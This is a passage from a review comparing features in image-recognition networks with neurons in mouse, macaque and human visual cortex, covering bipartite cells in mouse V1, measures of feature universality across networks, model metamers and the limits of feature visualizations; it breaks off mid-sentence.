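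This is better evidence of recurrence than matching pictures because the weights match too, which is the kind of evidence Olah and colleagues had asked for. But the researchers chose the examples for their likeness to the units in InceptionV1, and they give no count for the other networks. The agreement in depth is also rougher than it looks from the percentages. In AlexNet, the detectors are in the second convolutional layer, and moving one layer either way would change the figure by about 14 percentage points.

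### Searching for what a neuron tolerates

Ding and colleagues were studying invariances, the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response strong. The classic example is the complex cell, which keeps responding when a grating's stripes shift. The group used a model of each neuron to generate the images, so that they could find kinds of invariance they had not thought of in advance.

They recorded excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 while awake mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each, then fitted digital twins to the recordings. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, after correcting for noise in the recordings. Because the twins learned their features from the mouse recordings alone, they are better suited to a comparison with image-trained networks than the V4 models that take their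 features from such networks.

For each neuron, the group first computed the most exciting input. They then made 20 copies, added different random noise to each, and altered all 20 together to minimise

loss = (1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the predicted response to the most exciting input, and d is the difference in pixels between two images. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response is below 85 per cent of r*. An image at 80 per cent adds 0.05 to the sum, and one at 90 per cent adds nothing. The second term rewards the difference between the two most similar images, so the procedure cannot succeed by producing two clusters of near-copies. The group tried many values of λ and kept the largest at which all 20 images still reached 85 per cent. They chose that threshold because earlier work on simulated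 complex cells had found little extra variety below it.

The resulting images are the neuron's varied exciting inputs. For simulated simple cells, the same procedure produced 20 near-identical patches of stripes, while for simulated complex cells the stripes shifted from image to image. Some mouse neurons resembled one or the other, and some produced what looked like random crops of a single texture. In many neurons, part of the receptive field kept the same pattern in all 20 images while the rest showed different crops of one texture. The group named these neurons bipartite cells.

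To test this description, they built images according to a formula:

image = (variable part × texture) + (fixed part × most exciting input)

The texture is a large image that the model optimises so that random crops from it excite the neuron. The group found the variable part by identifying the pixels that differed most across the 20 images. They tried several sizes and kept the one that best combined strong responses with variety. This procedure divides every neuron's receptive field in two, whether or not the cell is clearly bipartite, so it doesn't give a count of bipartite cells.

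The group also calculated an index of how well the predicted response is maintained as the variable part grows. Its median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for V1 neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells, so the median V1 neuron was only about a third of the way from simple to complex. The neurons formed a continuous range, with no gap separating the bipartite ones.

### Results from living mice

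On later days, Ding and colleagues showed the images to the same neurons. In two mice, single varied inputs produced on average 74 per cent of the response to the most exciting input. In a larger set of 500 neurons in eight mice, the average over all 20 images was 75 per cent. The model had predicted at least 85 per cent, so it somewhat overestimated the neurons' tolerance.

Any image similar enough to the most exciting input might produce a strong response, so the researchers also tested whether the responses depended on how the images varied. They made control images that differed from the most exciting input in random ways, and by less than the varied inputs did. These drew only 55 per cent of the response to the varied inputs. Patches of photographs chosen to be equally close to the most exciting input drew 63 per cent.

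Mice have coarse vision, so the neurons might have been unable to distinguish the images. To check, the group trained a classifier on the activity of the whole recorded population. It identified which of two varied inputs the mouse had seen in a median of 80 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent by chance. V1 as a whole therefore encodes differences that have little effect on a single bipartite cell's response.

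In the main test, the two-part images produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied inputs, while images that filled the entire receptive field with texture produced only 31 per cent. The neurons therefore cannot be detecting texture across the whole receptive field. The comparison does not show that every part of the two-part description is right, because the fixed part comes directly from the neuron's best image and would improve any description that included it.

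With the fixed part removed, the most exciting input still drew 74 per cent of its usual response, but with the variable part removed it drew only 33 per cent. In the two-part images, replacing the fixed part with a random piece of a photograph cut the response to 55 per cent, and replacing the variable part with another neuron's texture cut it to 74 per cent. The variable part thus provides most of the drive, but the wrong pattern in the fixed part can reduce the response more than removing that part does. The group notes that their masks left some of the removed part visible, so the true effect of removal is probably larger.

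The group chose neurons for these experiments from the more tolerant half of the population in nine of the 14 mice, and sampled at random from the reliable, well-modelled neurons in the other five. They report that the results also held in the random samples. The percentages still exclude neurons that the model predicted poorly, which were about a fifth of those recorded in most mice.

### Ruling out other explanations

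Calcium imaging can mix the signals of neighbouring cells, so a cell that prefers a fixed pattern and a neighbour that tolerates shifts of a texture could together look like one bipartite cell. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on spikes recorded with electrodes in six other mice. Tolerance and the two-part index covered similar ranges in these cells, and neither measure rose with signs of contamination in the recording. This check is informative because the study's preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues), reports higher values on both measures for electrode signals that combine several cells.

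Eye movements could produce a similar illusion by blurring the boundary of a receptive field. The group fitted new models using only the trials in which the eye stayed close to its average position, about a third of them, and the two-part structure stayed the same. The two parts also did not match the centre and surround of a conventional receptive field. When the group mapped each neuron's receptive field with small light and dark dots, neither part lay consistently at the centre of the map.

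Two rival descriptions of the cells also did worse, although the group compared them only in the model. One blended the fixed pattern and the texture over the whole receptive field, as a mixture of simple and complex behaviour would. Its images reached 88 per cent of the response to the two-part images and 75 per cent of their variety, according to the preprint. The other gave both parts a texture that could shift, and its images reached only 69 per cent of the predicted response. This second result matters for the comparison with networks because the simplified detector above tolerates shifts on both sides.

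### The preference for frequency boundaries rests on the model

The mouse experiments show that the cells' receptive fields have two parts. The model provides most of the evidence that these parts prefer different spatial frequencies and that the cells respond to boundaries between fine and coarse patterns.

In the two-part images, the variable part had a higher median frequency than the fixed part for 76.5 per cent of neurons. The difference was only marginal for simulated simple and complex cells, so the procedure itself does not seem to create the preference. Ding and colleagues also measured how the predicted response changed with the frequency of natural patches in each part. Finer patterns in the fixed part went with weaker predicted responses for 79 per cent of neurons, and finer patterns in the variable part went with stronger ones for 65 per cent. These results agree in direction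 with the first, but the effects are small, with median correlations of −0.14 and 0.09.

To test whether the division corresponds to boundaries in real scenes, the group used 11,788 photographs of birds, with each bird's outline marked by hand. They ran over a million small crops through the model and compared each neuron's 100 most exciting crops with 100 random ones. The two parts lined up with bird and background significantly better in the exciting crops for 51 per cent of neurons, and worse for 5 per cent.

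The birds differ from their backgrounds in many ways, so the group replaced both with gratings while keeping the outlines. One set of images contained a single grating throughout. The other three sets had gratings that differed across the outline in orientation, in frequency or in both. The model predicted that 99.1 per cent of neurons would respond most to an image with a boundary: 39.2 per cent to a difference in frequency alone, 21.6 per cent to a difference in orientation alone, and 38.3 per cent to a difference in both.

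The finding that 99.1 per cent of neurons preferred a boundary is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four equally large image sets contained boundaries and chance alone would give 75 per cent. Images with two gratings also vary in more ways, so they have more chances to include the image a neuron responds to most. The comparison with simulated cells is better evidence, since 83 per cent of simple cells and 75 per cent of complex cells preferred a single grating from the same collection. The neurons' preference for frequency differences over orientation differences was moderate. When images with both differences are counted in each group, 77.5 per cent of neurons preferred an image with a frequency difference and 59.9 per cent preferred one with an orientation difference, compared with 50 per cent for each by chance.

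Experiments in living mice provide indirect support. For most cells, the two-part images that excited the neurons had a frequency difference between their parts. But these images also contained each neuron's own fixed pattern and texture, so the responses don't isolate the effect of frequency. Showing mice the same boundary with the fine and coarse sides exchanged would test that effect more directly.

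### Detector and cell, part by part

High-low frequency detectors and bipartite cells both prefer fine patterns on one side of the receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. This preference seems useful for separating objects from backgrounds. Ding and colleagues contrast it with that of classical simple and complex cells, which respond best to edges where brightness changes.

The mouse neurons and the network's detectors differ most clearly on the coarse side, where the mouse neurons usually need a particular pattern in a particular place. The network's detectors take their coarse input from a component that responds to coarse texture in general, so they should tolerate shifts on both sides. If they do, the description with two shifting textures fits them, although it did poorly for mouse neurons. This expectation comes from the weights. The drawn stimuli in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*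 varied orientation and frequency ratio, and did not test how the units respond when the pattern on one side shifts.

The two sides also contribute less equally in mouse neurons than in the network. The network's maps for fine and coarse texture are nearly opposite, so each side supplies half of the response in the simplified detector. Mouse neurons lost about two-thirds of their response without the variable part and about a quarter without the fixed part. A bipartite cell may be closer to a complex-like detector of fine texture with a simple-like detector of a coarse pattern attached.

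The mouse neurons also differ from high-low frequency detectors in how they respond to orientation. Both of the network's components respond in much the same way whatever a texture's orientation, so a boundary between equally fine vertical and horizontal stripes should barely excite a detector. About a fifth of the mouse neurons preferred that kind of boundary. These neurons may be more like other units in the network that respond to contrasts between textures.

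The proportions also differ. The network family contains 15 of the layer's 256 units, or about 6 per cent, whereas three-quarters of the mouse neurons analysed had the frequency preference. However, the two figures come from different criteria. The network researchers picked out a distinct family by inspecting the units, while the mouse group asked only which side of each receptive field was finer. A fair comparison would apply the mouse criterion to every unit in the layer. It might show that many ordinary units have a mild preference of this kind, or that the mouse has a small group of strongly tuned cells within a larger one.

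There is also little evidence about whether the two systems build the feature in the same way, because the weights onto a network detector are known but most of the connections onto a bipartite cell are not. The mouse study examined wiring using a dataset that combines recordings with electron microscopy of the same tissue. Based on 19 input cells and their 570 partners, it found that neurons tend to be slightly more tolerant than the neurons that feed them. Testing whether fine-texture and coarse-pattern cells converge on a bipartite cell would require several mapped inputs to the same cell, and Ding and colleagues expect further reconstruction of the tissue to make such tests possible.

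### Does this count as a confirmed prediction?

The extremely strong evidence for universality that Olah and colleagues had in mind requires finding a feature in networks before finding it in an animal. High-low frequency detectors fit this order, since Olah and colleagues described them in 2020 and the mouse preprint first appeared in 2023.

How the group found the mouse cells also supports the match with the network's feature. They optimised images using only the predicted responses of mouse neurons, and the two-part structure emerged from the results. An experimenter who had shown mice drawn high-low patterns would almost certainly have found a few neurons that responded, and could have mistaken them for confirmation.

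But a search with no target also cannot confirm or refute a particular prediction. The 2020 suggestion is one sentence in parentheses, with no species, brain area or expected share of neurons specified, so no result in the mouse could have contradicted it. The group found the match afterwards, when they compared their results with what others had found in networks. They also liken their texture cells to units in the hidden layers of image-trained networks. If the search had turned up a different kind of cell, the catalogue of network units might well have contained a counterpart for that too.

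The groups were also connected. The acknowledgements of *Zoom In* thank Sophia Sanborn for discussing links between the work and neuroscience, and the same name is in the mouse study's author list. The preprint credits this author with raising funds and with reviewing and editing the text, but not with conceiving the work. There is no sign that the network feature guided the search.

Ding and colleagues made their claim about artificial networks more modest between versions of their mouse study. In the abstract of the April 2025 preprint, they wrote that similar patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, "suggesting that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems." The abstract published in *Nature Neuroscience* in February 2026 leaves this out. The discussion in both versions says only that two-part tolerance with a frequency bias "may be a common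 feature" of the two kinds of system. Neither version's main text describes showing the group's stimuli to a network's units, and the group cites *High-Low Frequency Detectors* for the parallel.

The evidence supports the weaker wording. Researchers found an unexpected feature in networks, and others later found neurons in mouse V1 that share its most distinctive property but treat the coarse side differently. This is more than a visual resemblance, because the second group tested the two-part structure in living animals. It is not a confirmed prediction, because nobody stated beforehand what the neurons should do, and the matching property has the weakest support from the experiments in living animals.

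A proper test of universality is now fairly easy to design. The procedure for finding varied exciting inputs adapts one first developed for artificial networks, so it should run on the fifteen units with little change and would show whether their coarse side is fixed or tolerates variation. Researchers could also show mice the drawn stimuli, with their varied orientations and frequency ratios. If the researchers specified in advance which tuning curves would count as a match, the result could be evidence for or against universality, which the existing comparison cannot provide.

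### Frequency and blur boundaries in primates

Ding and colleagues leave open whether monkeys have bipartite cells, and note that primate V1 differs from mouse V1 in important ways. One reason to look for the cells in monkeys is that people use spatial frequency to decide which part of a scene is the object, and often see the finer region as the object in front. The mouse model showed a similar tendency. When the birds in the test images had the finer grating, the bipartite division lined up better with bird and background for 66 per cent of neurons and worse for 23 per cent.

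Another reason comes from the comparison of VGG-19 with macaque V1. The layer that best predicted V1 was the fifth of 16 convolutional layers, 31 per cent of the way through, which is about the depth at which high-low frequency detectors appear in other networks. This is only a hint, because the best layer depended partly on image size, and the prediction used a mixture of units to which the detectors may have contributed nothing.

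Visual areas beyond V1 may be a better place to look. Many V2 neurons appear to respond to the statistics of textures, information a neuron would need to compare the textures on two sides of a boundary. The V4 neurons in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* are also relevant because blurring an image reduces its high spatial frequencies. But a blurred silhouette has a soft edge between two plain areas, whereas a high-low frequency detector compares the patterns on the two sides. A V4 neuron could prefer blurred outlines and still ignore the difference between a sharp bird and the soft foliage behind it.

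An experiment in monkeys would need finer stimuli. In the mouse study, each pair of light and dark stripes in a "fine" grating spanned 5.8 to 15.6 degrees of visual angle, whereas in macaque V1 a pair two degrees wide already counts as coarse. The images in the mouse model were only 64 pixels wide, with each pixel covering about 1.9 degrees, so they could not contain stripe pairs narrower than about 3.9 degrees. The experimenter would need to choose fine and coarse patterns relative to each neuron's preferred frequency, and then vary the boundary's direction, the frequency ratio and the position of the pattern on each side separately.

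## Whether features shared by many networks are also shared with brains

Researchers hand-picked the network features described so far, so those comparisons cannot show how much of a network recurs in other networks, or whether the recurring parts resemble the brain more than the rest. Several groups have therefore scored every unit in a layer, or every direction in its activity, by how well it reappears in other networks. Some then compared the scores with brain recordings.

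### Pairing units in networks of the same design

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. They correlated each unit's activity on the ImageNet validation photographs with that of every unit in the same layer of another copy, and paired the unit with the most highly correlated one.

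In the first layer, 17 per cent of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three layers, and was 75 per cent in the fifth. This threshold is lenient, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. The first layer's edge and colour filters mostly recur, but most units in the third to fifth layers have no close counterpart even in a network with the same design and training images. The AlexNet units that best matched the solid-shape neurons in V4 came from the third layer, so a separately trained AlexNet may well lack some of them.

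A feature can recur in another network without a single matching unit. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might cover human faces with six units and another with five, leaving one without a partner. To look for such cases, they predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A few units were enough in the first two layers, on average 4.7 in the first and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor with or without the penalty, for reasons they did not fully understand. They conclude that networks learn the same small subspaces but represent them with different axes.

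Curve detectors illustrate the difference. Two detectors whose preferred directions differ by 36 degrees would have a correlation of only about 0.56 over drawn curves, given the harmonic shares that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1. Two networks whose detectors prefer different sets of directions would therefore look rather dissimilar when compared unit by unit.

### Common units and joint autoencoders

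In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues looked for common units in eight models, including image generators, convolutional networks and transformers. They used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures and ran these through five recognition networks. The group compared channels from any layer by enlarging their activity maps to a common size and correlating them over all positions in all pictures, so two channels had to respond in the same places to match. They kept a pair only if each channel was among the other's five best matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading, the colour red and parts such as noses.

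Requiring a mutual match removes many chance pairings, but not those that arise because things occur together in images. In one picture, a generator channel and a recognition channel both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the tongue was not visible. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can pick up spurious correlations of this kind. The method also failed on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) has since matched units in diffusion transformers of four sizes with units in image-and-text networks, so matching does not fail for all diffusion models.

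Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided pairing altogether by training one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of three vision transformers. DINOv2 had learned without labels, SigLIP from images paired with text, and ViT from labelled ImageNet photographs. Each network has its own encoder, which turns its activity into a code of 6,144 features, and its own decoder, which turns the code back into activity. At each training step, the procedure encodes the activity of one randomly chosen network and uses that code to rebuild the activity of all three:

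error = Σⱼ ‖ activity of network j − rebuilt activity of network j ‖

A feature lowers this error most when it helps to rebuild every network, so training favours a common list.

More than 1,000 of the features were active about equally often in the three networks. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a feature could respond to different images in each network. Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature was active in all three networks at the same place in the same image. These shared activations made up 27 per cent of a feature's activations in DINOv2, 33 per cent in ViT and 34 per cent in SigLIP. For the hundred or so most important features, the figure was 50 to 80 per cent.

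Training one autoencoder jointly on several networks partly creates the sharing it is used to measure. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each network, only 23 to 38 per cent of the joint features had a close counterpart among the separate ones. They interpret the rest as shared features that separate training misses, but some could equally be compromises between the networks that no single network would need.

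The most widely shared features were also reported to matter most for rebuilding the activity, with a correlation of 0.89 among features that often coincide. Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined, because a feature that is active more often has more chances to coincide across networks and also has higher average activity, which enters the importance score.

### Universal dimensions and the human visual cortex

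In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) linked the features that networks share with each other to those they share with the brain. They assembled three sets of trained networks. The first had 20 copies of ResNet-18 with different starting weights. The second had 19 networks of different designs, including transformers, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The third had nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, telling how an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. They added 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 as a control.

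Chen and Bonner compared dimensions instead of single units. For each layer, they kept only each channel's strongest response anywhere in the image, which discards position. They then calculated the principal components of the layer's activity over 72,128 photographs and ranked them by variance. This gave about 229,000 dimensions from the trained networks.

To score a dimension's universality, they predicted it from a weighted sum of all the sampled units in another network, then correlated the prediction with the true values on photographs not used in the fit. They did this with each of the other networks in the set and took the median correlation. If the correlations from three networks are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the dimension's universality is 0.8.

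The brain similarity score is calculated the same way, but with a person's brain activity in place of the other network and the mean over people in place of the median. The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people viewed photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of brain activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels, which are 1.8 millimetres wide in this dataset. Both scores use the 872 photographs that all eight people saw.

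Most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and brain similarity, and a small minority scored high on both. Hardly any were similar to the brain but found in only a few networks. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures. Dimensions that vary more tend to be more universal, so the last column controls for each dimension's rank by variance.

| Set of networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Allowing for component rank |
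|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different designs | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correlation is highest in the untrained networks, so a high correlation does not show that the networks learned anything. Untrained networks also share dimensions, because photographs have regular statistics that remain after random filtering, but these dimensions have much lower brain-similarity scores than those shared by trained networks.

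Chen and Bonner then tested how many of a network's dimensions matter for representational similarity analysis, a standard comparison with the brain. The analysis measures how different the responses to each pair of images are in the network and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. When they reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, the networks' scores fell little if at all, and rose slightly on average.

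*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024), which Bonner co-wrote, reports that people share a visual code with far more than ten dimensions, its variance spread over nearly four orders of magnitude of them. It concludes that methods that look only at the most prominent dimensions miss most of the information about the image. This is compatible with ten dimensions being enough to produce the usual similarity score, because the dimensions that vary most have the most influence on the differences between images. The score is therefore a crude measure for questions about a particular feature.

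### Objections to the brain comparison

Olah and colleagues' warning about correlated features, such as fur and dogs, applies to dimensions too, and using weighted sums makes agreement even easier to find. Chen and Bonner addressed the problem with weighted sums by repeating the analysis with only the single best predictor, and they found the same pattern. They have no similar check for the correlations, since more natural photographs would contain the same ones.

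Brain imaging also averages over neurons. A voxel of this size contains on the order of a hundred thousand of them, and the curvature patches in macaque V4 are less than a millimetre across. A match between a network dimension and voxels therefore cannot show that any single neuron has the same tuning as that dimension.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with electrode recordings. For each of 162 networks, the researchers measured how similarly the layer before the output represents 22,248 object photographs, and summarized those similarities with 50 dimensions. They then matched dimensions one to one between networks to measure how universal each was. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in macaque inferotemporal cortex, with a correlation of 0.74 across networks.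 Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted that activity better than the other half. The recordings combine the spikes of several cells near each electrode, so they are much finer than a voxel but don't isolate single neurons.

Mahner and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Hosseini and colleagues, along with Chen and Bonner, for the finding that structure shared between networks fits human visual cortex better than structure specific to one network. The studies are not fully independent, because Bonner is also an author of the 2026 paper.

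The networks are not independent samples either, because most learned from ImageNet or similar collections, in which people chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Chen and Bonner note that networks trained to count red pixels would share a highly "universal" dimension of no wider interest. In a preliminary analysis of four networks trained on different kinds of image (single objects, complex scenes, faces and places), they still found shared dimensions, and these were again the most similar to the brain. Mahner and colleagues found little effect of training data among seven networks of one design.

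These checks make it unlikely that the features are shared because of one particular dataset. But all the images are photographs, so the sharing could still come from the habits of photographers rather than the structure of the visual world. Training networks on images unlike anything people see would be a stricter test.

### Images that only one network treats as the same

Predictions from photographs reveal little about what a network ignores, so Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same because they drive the cones equally. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activity at a chosen layer of a network. The group made each one by starting from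 random noise and adjusting the pixels until the layer's activity matched. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the photographed object in the metamer.

Volunteers sorted the images into 16 categories. Images matched to photographs at a network's early layers were recognisable and looked much like the originals, but recognition fell with depth, nearly to chance for the last layers of standard networks. The networks still classified the images correctly. The result held for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Training networks on images with small changes designed to mislead them made the matched images more recognisable, though never as recognisable as photographs.

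Four of the first five networks that Feather and colleagues tested were among the 11 best on a leading benchmark for predicting neural responses. Across networks, the benchmark scores for V1, V2, V4 and inferotemporal cortex had no significant correlation with how well people could recognise the images. A network can therefore predict neural responses to photographs well and still be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people.

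Other networks mostly failed to recognise these images too, and those they did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. This partly supports Chen and Bonner. Much of what separates a network from people also separates it from other networks, so the idiosyncratic part of a network is a poor guide to the brain, whatever the network's benchmark score. Feather and colleagues consider whether each person might also have private invariances, which nobody can test without full access to a brain. They doubt it mainly because some changes to training and design reduced the networks' private invariances, so a recognition system does not need them.

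The test concerns recognition of whole objects. Passing it does not show that a network works like the brain, because a system that copied its input unchanged would pass, and a network that fails may still contain features that the brain uses. The test's main evidence about early features comes from a comparison of two versions of AlexNet. One had a first stage modelled on V1, with fixed Gabor filters, and the other blurred its signals before reducing their resolution, which avoids false patterns. Both resisted misleading image changes equally well, but the blurring version produced more recognisable images. V1-like filters at the front of a network evidently do not give the later layers human-like invariances.

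### Curves, colour and frequency contrast

Of the hand-picked families, colour has the most support from these surveys. First-layer filters mostly recur between copies of AlexNet, the joint autoencoder found features for yellow and for blue in all three transformers, and a channel for red recurs in Dravid and colleagues' collection. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) describes the main components that people share in early visual cortex. Images close together in these components often have similar colours, textures or overall shapes, but do not group by category. Almost any colour code could produce a colour match at this level, so the match does not show whether a unit compares red with green pixels or L with M cones, or whether it is double-opponent.

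The joint autoencoder also produced a feature that the group labels "curves", which is new evidence that transformers represent them. The feature is in the final layers, far from InceptionV1's curve detectors, and DINOv2 responded more strongly to larger curves than the other two networks did. The group based the label on photographs and optimised images. Nobody has tested the feature with drawn curves, so its tuning for direction and radius is unknown. Chen and Bonner's method keeps only the strongest response in the image, which removes the position of a curve on the object, so it would miss most of what makes V4 neurons distinctive.

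None of these studies reports a shared feature for a change from fine to coarse texture. The joint autoencoder learned a shared feature for objects against a background, such as birds against the sky, but many cues besides spatial frequency could activate it. Li and colleagues did not check whether the high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet's second layer had matching units in another copy of the network.

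Mahner and colleagues studied the layer before the output, where a network trained to name objects should be organised by meaning. Raters described 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions as at least partly about meaning, such as animals or food, and dimensions for purely visual properties were no more common among universal dimensions than among network-specific ones. These results may not count against the three families, because low-level features could be widely shared in early layers and barely appear in the last ones. Chen and Bonner found highly universal dimensions at every depth they sampled. A direct test would give each curve, colour and high-low frequency unit in InceptionV1 a universality score and a brain score, and compare them with the scores of the other units in the same layer.

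## How differences in method limit the comparison

Scoring every unit in a layer would prevent researchers from picking their favourite examples, but it would not make units and neurons comparable. A unit responds to an image the same way every time, whereas a neuron's responses vary from one presentation to the next. Researchers can test a unit on millions of images, but they often have only an hour or two and a limited set of pictures to test a neuron. Some of these differences make units and neurons look more alike than they are, and others make them look less alike.

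### Selection on both sides

Researchers can inspect every unit in a network, but they mostly publish the ones that are easy to interpret. The ten curve detectors of InceptionV1 come from a layer of 480 units. Physiologists record from far fewer cells, and electrodes are more likely to pick up neurons that are large and fire often, because their spikes stand out from the background. Experimenters then drop the cells that respond poorly to their stimuli. Pasupathy and Connor completed their silhouette tests on 109 of the 409 V4 neurons they isolated.

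Showing only clear examples from each side makes vision networks and the visual cortex look more alike than they are, because it leaves out the cases that don't match. Suppose that 25 per cent of the neurons in an area respond clearly to curves, but only 2 per cent of the units in a layer do. A figure showing ten good examples of each would look the same as if the shares were equal. Ringach found a mismatch of this kind for simple cells by plotting whole populations.

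A larger network is also more likely to contain a unit that resembles a given neuron by chance. If a random unit has one chance in a thousand of resembling the neuron, a layer of 480 units has a 38 per cent chance of containing at least one match, and the whole network of roughly 10,000 units almost certainly contains one.

Researchers who use digital twins usually also drop the neurons that the twin predicts poorly. If the twin takes its features from an image-trained network, these are the neurons that the network's features describe worst, so the remaining neurons will resemble network units partly because of this selection. In *Letting the neural code speak*, the prediction threshold removed 48 per cent of the recorded V4 neurons.

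Researchers can easily sample a network's units at random, but they cannot sample neurons that way with an electrode. They can, however, report every cell they isolate, including the unresponsive ones, and apply the same exclusion rule to the network's units. Calcium imaging comes closer to a fair sample because the microscope records every labelled cell in view.

### How far feature visualizations can mislead

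Many of the parallels between units and neurons began with feature visualizations, which are images optimized to excite a unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that anyone who can edit a network can make these images show whatever they like. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images being optimized. An altered feather detector still responds to feathers in photographs, but during optimization it gives the response of a different unit, such as a donut detector, so its feature visualization shows a donut. Altering the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

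A second trick, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that optimized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay silent until an original unit's response exceeds the highest level that photographs produce. Optimizing an image for each of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture every time, and the network's accuracy did not change.

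A third experiment is more relevant to comparisons with the brain because it used an unaltered InceptionV1, and the networks in those comparisons are also unaltered. Geirhos and colleagues made feature visualizations for last-layer units, which each represent a known category. In every earlier layer, they compared the activity produced by each visualization with the activity produced by photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. An image optimized for the "cat" unit therefore activates that unit through earlier activity that has little in common with what a photograph of a cat produces.

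This finding matters most for comparisons between deep units and neurons late in the ventral pathway. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors form in the fourth and fifth layers, so an optimized image has passed through few steps where it could diverge from photographs. Tests with drawn stimuli and studies of the weights also support the account of these units. But Geirhos and colleagues did not run their check on units this early, and doing so would be easy.

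Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit on predicting a unit's responses from visualizations. Visualization can show the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses. Suppose someone knows both images and both responses, 10 and 0, and has to predict the response to a new image. A guess of 5 is never wrong by more than 5, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. Among the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, accurate prediction could be guaranteed only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

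The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that visualizations usually mislead. It applies equally to a neuron's most exciting input, which is also the peak of an unknown function. Showing the animal that image confirms that the neuron responds strongly to it, but not how the neuron responds to other images. The varied exciting inputs that Ding and colleagues made for mouse neurons reveal more, because they include many different images that produce near-peak responses.

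### How much the pictures help people

Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how much feature visualizations help people predict a unit's response. Participants chose which of two square patches, covering different parts of an image, would change the response more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without a visualization and 68 per cent of the time with one, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Simpler aids worked about as well. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) had reported that photographs that strongly excite a unit help people predict its responses better than feature visualizations do.

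Newer methods try to make the pictures more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) limits how strongly each spatial frequency can appear in the image. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) say that current methods still often produce unrecognizable images with repeated patterns and artefacts. Their method pushes the image towards the distribution of features that real images produce. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that a method that allows only natural-looking images could hide a unit's dependence on something that looks unnatural.

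The same trade-off affects pictures made for neurons. The DeepTune method for V4 penalises very large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so its images come out smooth. If researchers use similar penalties when optimizing images for units and neurons, some of the resemblance will come from the penalties. A useful control would be to make pictures the same way for units with random weights and see how V4-like they look.

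### Photographs and drawn shapes

Optimized images are hard to replace with photographs, because few photographs bring a neuron close to its highest response. Ding and colleagues used their model of mouse V1 to search 41 million crops of photographs. Only 0.006 per cent produced at least 85 per cent of a neuron's highest predicted response. At that rate, a set of 5,100 photographs, the number each mouse saw, would contain on average 0.3 such images per neuron. The rare crops that did reach this level closely resembled the optimized images but were less varied, so an experimenter who used only photographs would tend to underestimate the range of images that excite a neuron.

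Drawn shapes have a different bias, because they reveal tuning only for the properties the experimenter varies. Some of the AlexNet units that passed the silhouette test responded to lines or texture in photographs, so the test overstated their likeness to V4 neurons. But the silhouettes also put the network at a disadvantage. Pasupathy and Connor chose a colour to suit each neuron and scaled the shapes to its receptive field, whereas Pospisil and colleagues, in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed every unit white shapes of one standard size. They expect that black shapes on a white background would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects. Fitting the colour and size to each unit would remove this disadvantage.

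### Neuron models that borrow a network's features

Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The DeepTune framework for modeling and characterizing neurons in visual cortex*, predicted each V4 neuron's firing from the activity of a network trained on ImageNet. Leaving out the time delays, their model is

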